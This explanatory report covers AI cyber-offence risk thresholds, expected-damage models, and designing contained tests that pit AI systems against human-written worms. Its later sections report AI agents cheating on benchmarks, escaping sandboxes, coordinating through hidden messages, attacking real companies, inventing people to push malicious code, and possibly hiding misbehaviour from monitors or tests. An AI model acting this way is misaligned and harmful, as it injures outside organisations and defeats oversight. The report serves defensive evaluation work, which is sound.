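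The chance that nobody attacks is the product of (1 − p) for all five classes. The expected damage from the first major attack is therefore:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

Here D is the damage that one such worm would do. If an attack is 20% likely and would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion.

The next example uses Halstead and Righetti's median estimates of willingness, but the capabilities are invented. The new AI model raises only lone professionals' capability, from 1% to 25%.

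| Attacker | Willingness | Capability before | Chance of attack before | Capability after | Chance of attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professionals | 85% | 1% | 0.85% | 25% | 21.25% |
| Criminal groups | 4% | 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 0.8% |
| States such as North Korea | 4% | 70% | 2.8% | 70% | 2.8% |
| Leading states | 3% | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

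The change raises the chance of at least one attack from 7.3% to 26.3%. If the worm would do $10 billion in damage, as NotPetya did, the new model adds about $1.9 billion a year in expected damage, raising it from about $0.7 billion to $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti's own calculation, which also has wide margins of error, gives an increase of roughly $1–10 billion.

Nearly all the extra risk in the example comes from people who would like to release a worm but can't. Halstead and Righetti base their high estimates for hobbyists and lone professionals on the many worms that individuals released between 1998 and 2005. They think criminal groups are much less willing because a destructive worm attracts too much police attention. A state that wants money has little reason to write another worm like WannaCry, because WannaCry's ransom addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North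 Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

The survey respondents disagreed about this. The median expert put the willingness of criminal groups at 60%, of states such as North Korea at 57% and of leading states at 35%. With those numbers and the same invented capabilities, the chance of an attack would be 66% before the new model and 73% after it, so the model would add only about $0.7 billion in expected damage. Giving individuals the same ability makes less difference when states are already more willing to attack. But a 66% chance every year is hard to believe, since nothing comparable to NotPetya has appeared since 2017. Either the experts' estimates are too high or states are less capable than the example assumes.

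The model also handles large groups badly. It multiplies the chance that somebody is willing by the chance that a random member is capable, as if only one person would ever try. Suppose ten lone professionals want to release a worm and each has a 25% chance of being able to develop one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, but the model would use 25%. Its estimate of the risk could therefore be too low. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate number for the size of each class might have been better.

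Another simplification raises the estimate. The calculation leaves out the help that the same AI would give defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws first. Halstead and Righetti omit this because they consider the net effect uncertain and likely to change over time.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including four experts.

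Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which a model had reached the threshold and anyone could download it without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti report that the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second world. Median expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. This exceeds the risk model's estimate, probably in part because the risk model counts only the first major attack.

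The survey is weak evidence for any particular number. With only four experts, the median could move a long way if one of them changed their mind. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts largely for their availability, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Most questions were about a hypothetical situation, so nobody can ever score the answers. Respondents had no chance to discuss their estimates with one another, and they all read the same 16-page summary by Halstead and Righetti, so their broad agreement on the size of the risk is less reassuring than if they had started from different evidence.

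Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk. One was to keep the model private and make it refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give trusted defenders four months with it before anyone could download it. The median respondent thought each would help, but estimates of how much varied widely. Several doubted that four months was long enough. OpenAI's release of Astra used something like both measures, but OpenAI did not promise to make the model downloadable later.

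The report is inconsistent about when respondents expected a model to reach the threshold. In one place, the median expert forecast is 2031 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2029. In another, they are 2032 and 2030. The difference hardly matters now, because respondents made these forecasts before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now look conservative.

### Damage lines

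California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold. Halstead and Righetti put it at more than $100 billion, and the framework's own wording is "hundreds of billions".

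OpenAI uses both scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, covers cyber offence among other risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which closely follows SB 53. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

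For cyber risks, SB 53's threshold covers only a model that carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight. That fits an AI system that breaks into networks or spreads by itself, but it fits less well when a person uses a model to write a worm and then releases the worm. The law also counts damage to property or loss of it, so it may not count most of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in losses, which was revenue lost by the victims' customers.

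Damage lines sort the two 2017 worms quite differently from a bar based on what the worms could do.

| Bar | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in damage | Borderline, at $1–4 billion | Above, if lost revenue counts |
| $10 billion in damage, as in the survey | Below | Borderline |
| $100 billion in damage | Below | Below |
| Uses an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue | Meets it | Meets it |
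| Spreads by itself from one organisation to another | Meets it | Fails, by design |

NotPetya did more damage than WannaCry, but only WannaCry meets a threshold based on the ability to spread between organisations. They tie on exploit quality because they used the same exploit. Neither comes near OpenAI's $100 billion threshold, although modest changes to the code might have brought either of them there. A model that could write a worm as good as WannaCry might therefore fall below that threshold or reach it, depending on whether the worm had a kill switch.

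The damage thresholds also leave out probability. A 1% chance of a $100 billion attack and a certain $1 billion attack have the same expected cost, but only the first attack is large enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. No test of a model can show which side of a damage threshold it is on, so developers need a calculation like Halstead and Righetti's to convert a test result into a sum of money. The willingness estimates alone can change that sum severalfold.

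### Tying thresholds to past attacks

The best reason to use past malware as a threshold is that it doesn't change. Companies write the definitions of "hardened", "severe" and "meaningfully assist", decide whether a model meets them and can rewrite them when a model gets close, but they can't change what EternalBlue did. The consequences of a past attack are also known, at least roughly, so a lawmaker who hears that a model can produce another NotPetya has some idea of what that means.

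On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, and that Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits on how far AI should surpass human capabilities, using perplexity alongside other tests.

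Perplexity is easy to measure, but a score of 0.76 doesn't show whether a model can take over a network. Developers also use different test data, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer while its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki acknowledges both problems. Comparing a model with past malware is harder, but the result is much easier to interpret.

The main argument against using past attacks as thresholds is that they become less relevant as defences improve. A model that reproduced EternalBlue would pose little new danger today. Testers can avoid this by requiring an equally powerful exploit against current software, but that makes the threshold somewhat less fixed.

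A threshold based on the worst past attacks might also come too late. A model that can match NotPetya can already help someone do $10 billion in damage, and its developer needs safeguards in place before it reaches that point. This is a reason to set an earlier warning level, which developers could still base on past malware.

A more serious problem is that the next major attack may not resemble the last one. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for new routes to harm, which a list of old worms can't include. Halstead and Righetti name three kinds of worm that might do comparable damage without elite exploits. One combines many weaker exploits of less popular software. Another relies on users doing something ordinary, such as visiting a well-known website. The third rewrites itself as it spreads to get around defences. Halstead and Righetti warn that AI could make some of these worms possible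 before it can produce elite exploits.

Halstead and Righetti's approach seems better than using WannaCry or NotPetya as a pass mark. They used the 2017 attacks to identify which ability had been scarce, then set a threshold for that ability. This avoids treating a worm's luck or kill switch as a measure of skill. But their threshold would miss the Toronto worm, which took over most of its test network using published flaws, default passwords and configuration mistakes. A threshold for such worms would have to measure how many kinds of machine a model can get into through ordinary weaknesses, and whether it can keep spreading from them without help.

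## How a fair and safe test could be built

A threshold like that needs a test that runs AI systems and human-written worms on the same machines under the same rules. Nobody appears to have published one. The design proposed below combines existing practices, mostly those of AISI, the large AI developers and the Toronto researchers.

### The proposed design

The test would compare the AI system with two kinds of human-written malware. The first is the original reference malware for the ability being tested, such as Slammer for speed or Conficker for reach. The second is a new worm that a team of professionals writes for current machines, with a fixed budget and deadline. The new worm is needed because patches have made the old worms' exploits nearly useless. The AI system's developers would get the same budget as the human team for computing power, tools and staff.

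Testers can estimate how well an old worm worked without releasing it. For Slammer, the growth model and published measurements give a doubling time close to the one researchers observed. For malware that depended more on the details of each machine, testers could use a harmless stand-in that leaves a marker where the payload would have gone. Before testing any AI system, they should check that the stand-in roughly reproduces the historical result on machines from the original malware's time. They can use a small network to measure how often an exploit works and how long each infection takes, but they would have to simulate effects that depend on scale, such as the congestion that slowed Slammer after three minutes.

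Each contestant would run on two sealed networks with the same number of machines, doing the same jobs and connected in the same way. One network would have the software and defences of the original worm's time, and the other would have today's.

| Contestant | Period network | Present network |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware, or a stand-in | Checks that the test reproduces the historical result | Shows how much defences have improved |
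| New worm by a human team | Shows how much later knowledge helps | Sets the human score |
| AI system | Shows whether it can match the historical result | Sets the AI score |

The human and AI scores on the present network matter most, because on a network from 2008 an AI system can use everything published about Conficker since then. The human team can too, so its lead over the original worm shows how much of the AI's lead could come from hindsight.

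Most machines in the test network should have only the flaws that current software happens to have, unlike those in the Toronto network. The network also needs working security software and live defenders, or there will be no detections to measure.

After launch, nobody may choose a target, approve a step or repair a failure, and staff can only stop a run. Each run lasts up to seven days, as in Toronto, and testers record progress throughout so they can also see which side was ahead after an hour or a day. The budget covers preparation and failed attempts as well as the run.

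Testers would then report four results for each contestant: which machines it broke into, how fast and how far it spread, how long it stayed undetected, and what it cost. If they also want a single verdict, they should decide before the first run how to combine the results.

### How many runs it would take

AISI gave two versions of Mythos Preview ten attempts each at its simulated company network, and the number of successes rose from three to six. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates are about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results.

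Overlapping intervals don't prove that a difference is due to chance, so the difference is worth testing directly. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time.

Ten runs were never likely to settle the matter. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten runs would give a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs that each version needs is:

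n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 30% and 60%, the numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so n is 42. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative and suits small samples, requires about 49. The table gives approximate figures for that test.

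| True success rates | Runs needed for each system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 13 |
| 30% and 60% | 49 |
| 30% and 50% | 103 |
| 50% and 60% | 408 |

Separating 30% from 60% would take 98 runs in total and cost about $16,500 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Time is the bigger problem. At seven days each, the runs would take almost two years if done one after another, or seven weeks if done on 15 copies of the network at once.

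Testers can learn more from each run by counting the machines a program copies itself to, instead of recording only success or failure. The Toronto worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, plus or minus 3.2. If 3.2 is the standard deviation between runs, 15 runs place the true average between about 18.6 and 22.2. About 17 runs per contestant would then be enough to detect a difference of 3.2 machines.

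These calculations assume that runs are independent, but AI agents can break that assumption. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which one agent left public messages offering to work with others. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Any test that counts runs as separate evidence has to keep them from affecting each other, for example by giving each run its own copy of the network and deleting the copy afterwards.

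Fifty runs on one network are poor evidence about any other network. Five runs on each of ten networks would be better, but runs on the same network tend to have similar results. If their correlation is 0.3, the 50 runs provide about as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or roughly 23, independent runs. Testing every contestant on the same ten networks makes up for some of this loss, because an unusually easy network then helps all of them.

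Comparing four abilities separately also gives four chances of a false result. If the contestants are equally good and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false result, the chance of at least one is up to about 19%. Testers could lower the risk on each comparison to 1.25%, but they would need more runs.

### Training data and tools

An AI system may do well only because it read about the famous worms in training. The best remedy is to include flaws that became public after the training data ended, as the Toronto researchers and OpenAI have done, along with programs written for the test. If a system does much worse on these than on famous flaws of similar difficulty, it was probably relying on memory. The system should still be able to look things up, since the human team can, but only in a fixed library inside the sealed network.

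Poor tools can make a system look weaker than it is. Guan and colleagues suspected that small models could reason well enough to attack networks but lacked technical knowledge. A small model might correctly work out that a web server is vulnerable to a certain attack but not know the exact commands. Their harness supplied this kind of information, and the worm spread. The result supports their explanation, but it also means that the score reflects the model and the harness together.

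People who want the system to do well should build its tools using practice networks, then leave the tools unchanged for the real test. Having two teams do this independently would be better still. If their scores differed widely, the scores would reflect the teams' skill at building tools as much as the model's ability.

### Cheating

A system can also get a high score by breaking the rules. For this reason, METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, could not get a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

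According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

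| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have finished some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving those attempts out can also skew the estimate, because models probably cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the 270-hour figure very hard to believe.

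An AI system's score in a test of worms could depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose the system succeeds without cheating in 15 of 50 runs, cheats in 15 and fails in 20. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if testers leave out the runs with cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The gap comes from the scoring rule, so more runs would not narrow it.

Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, because hacking largely consists of doing what a system's owner did not intend. An AI system that broke into the scoring computer would show real skill, but not the ability to spread through the network. Testers should list in advance what is in scope, count any success outside that scope as a failure, and report it separately. If the system exploits a fault in the test, testers should fix it and rerun the test. The same rules should apply to the human team.

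METR also believes that prompt wording affects how often models cheat, so testers should use the same wording for every model and publish it.

OpenAI had a related problem with ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws. A model has to use the flaw in each program to retrieve a secret text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved had obtained the right text by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they got it. But the agents had read the public version of the test, which does check, so they kept looking for proper solutions, and some of them looked inside the systems of a real company.

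### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents found previously unknown flaws in shared infrastructure, got online and left messages for one another about what they had found. In July 2026 they broke into dozens of servers at the company Hugging Face, and they later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others.

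OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

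Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models reached the internet without breaking through any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test environment connected. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access.

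In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

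This review had missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticises Anthropic for taking roughly three months to detect an April incident, the earliest of those it initially reported.

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

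Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the totals are weaker evidence of a large difference between the models than they appear to be.

The table shows the main changes each organisation made or announced. The entries for Anthropic come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

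| Organisation | What went wrong | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke through the isolation | Stronger separation from the internet and internal networks; monitoring of the models' written reasoning; a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | A supposedly sealed network was open | Checks of the isolation before each evaluation; live monitoring that can block an action; prompts that state what is in scope; the same requirements for outside testers |
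| AISI | Agents had open internet access and no live monitoring | Internet access only with a specific justification; live monitoring; checks that each task has an intended solution |

These are sensible changes, but nobody can yet tell how well they work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and the next incident may look different.

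### Keeping a worm inside

An escape from a worm test could be worse than any of these incidents, because the worm might keep spreading after the test ended. The test network should have no internet connection, so staff should copy in any software it needs beforehand. They also need a way to shut down the whole network from outside, because someone stopping the worm's copies one by one may miss one, as the Toronto researchers did.

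Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have a model look for holes in the test environment's isolation before an evaluation begins. The model is closely supervised and told to stop and report any it finds. Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has connected the network by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to conclude that real systems are part of the exercise.

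Impossible tasks are a particular danger. In all three organisations' incidents, some agents went out of scope after getting stuck, though AISI's agents sometimes did so even when they had what they needed. A realistic network will contain machines that no contestant can enter, so the task should not be to infect every machine. Contestants could instead be told to infect as many as they can from a fixed list and to stop when they see no further way in. Stopping early would then be an acceptable result.

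Isolation is easiest with an open-weight model, which can run entirely inside the sealed network. The most capable models run on their developers' servers, so testing them would require one connection from the sealed network to those servers. Anthropic's guidance allows only that connection by default. Running the whole test in a sealed part of the developer's data centre would be safer, but outside testers would then depend on the developer for access.

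People might also try to steal the worm. In a separate security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A laboratory with a working AI worm would be a more attractive target.

### Systems that think they are in a test

A system that recognises a test may hold back to seem less capable, or take risks it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence about risk-taking, though it is hard to interpret.

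Anthropic at first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdraws part of that explanation. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

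In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. But when the newer models took harmful actions in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, they always wrote beforehand that the environment was simulated, which was true. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being tested.

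This problem is less serious for a test of skill than for a test of restraint, because testers measuring skill can truthfully tell the system that it has permission to attack a sealed test network and should do its best. The system might still hold back, so testers could vary the instructions between runs and look for unexplained failures at steps it usually completes.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it isn't enough. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A monitor that stops the run when traffic leaves the permitted addresses would avoid this mistake. METR also worries about hidden misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly, but would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might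 have learned to evade detection.

### Full tests, partial tests and simulation

In a full test, a worm breaks into a machine, installs itself and attacks the next machine from there. This gives the best evidence, but it requires building a worm that can do all of this, and that worm remains dangerous after the test even if nothing goes wrong.

Partial tests measure the steps separately, as the Toronto researchers did when they tested whether their worm could install its model on captured machines. The results are hard to combine. Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time at each of three steps. If failures at different steps are unrelated, it completes all three 51% of the time. If all three steps fail in the same runs, it does so 80% of the time, and if no two steps ever fail in the same run, 40%. Testing two steps together in some of the runs would narrow this range.

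Simulation is the safest option and can cover millions of machines, but the result depends on the success rates people choose. Anthropic has also used a language model to invent the responses of the computers under attack. The model being tested, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating was possible, tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. This kind of simulation can show what a model will try to do, but not whether its attacks would work on real computers.

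Partial tests and simulation are probably enough in most cases. If an AI system's exploits rarely work, or if the system can't install itself, a full test would add danger but very little information. A full test makes sense only when the partial results leave real doubt about whether the AI system would beat the human team.

Testers don't need to build a worm that both spreads and hides. They could measure detection with a program that cannot copy itself, and spread with a worm that, like the Toronto one, isn't designed to hide. Separate scores would miss the trade-off between speed and stealth, but that seems acceptable.

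### What to publish

The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for openness. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and it found the fourth while preparing transcripts for METR to review. Without these disclosures and reviews, some of the affected organisations might still not know that anyone had broken in.

Publishing everything would be a mistake, though, because working exploits help attackers and public details of a test can spoil it. The OpenAI agents learned how ExploitGym works from its public paper and code, and future models may have the same material in their training data. Guan and colleagues withhold the worm's code and some details of its reasoning and tools, and they are arranging for vetted researchers to request access. They also plan to release their test network, which will help other researchers check the work, but a fair test of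 a later model will need a new network.

It seems best for testers to publish the rules, prompts, budgets, scores and the result of every run, including runs they stopped or excluded. The exploits, the worm and any network still in use should stay private. Testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the scoring plan before the first run, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed it.

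Outside reviewers would need access to the private material and the freedom to report what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

The developer can also limit what reviewers examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had left their first message in May. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information with METR. A contract for a worm test could go further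 by letting the developer remove details that would help an attacker, but not scores or conclusions.
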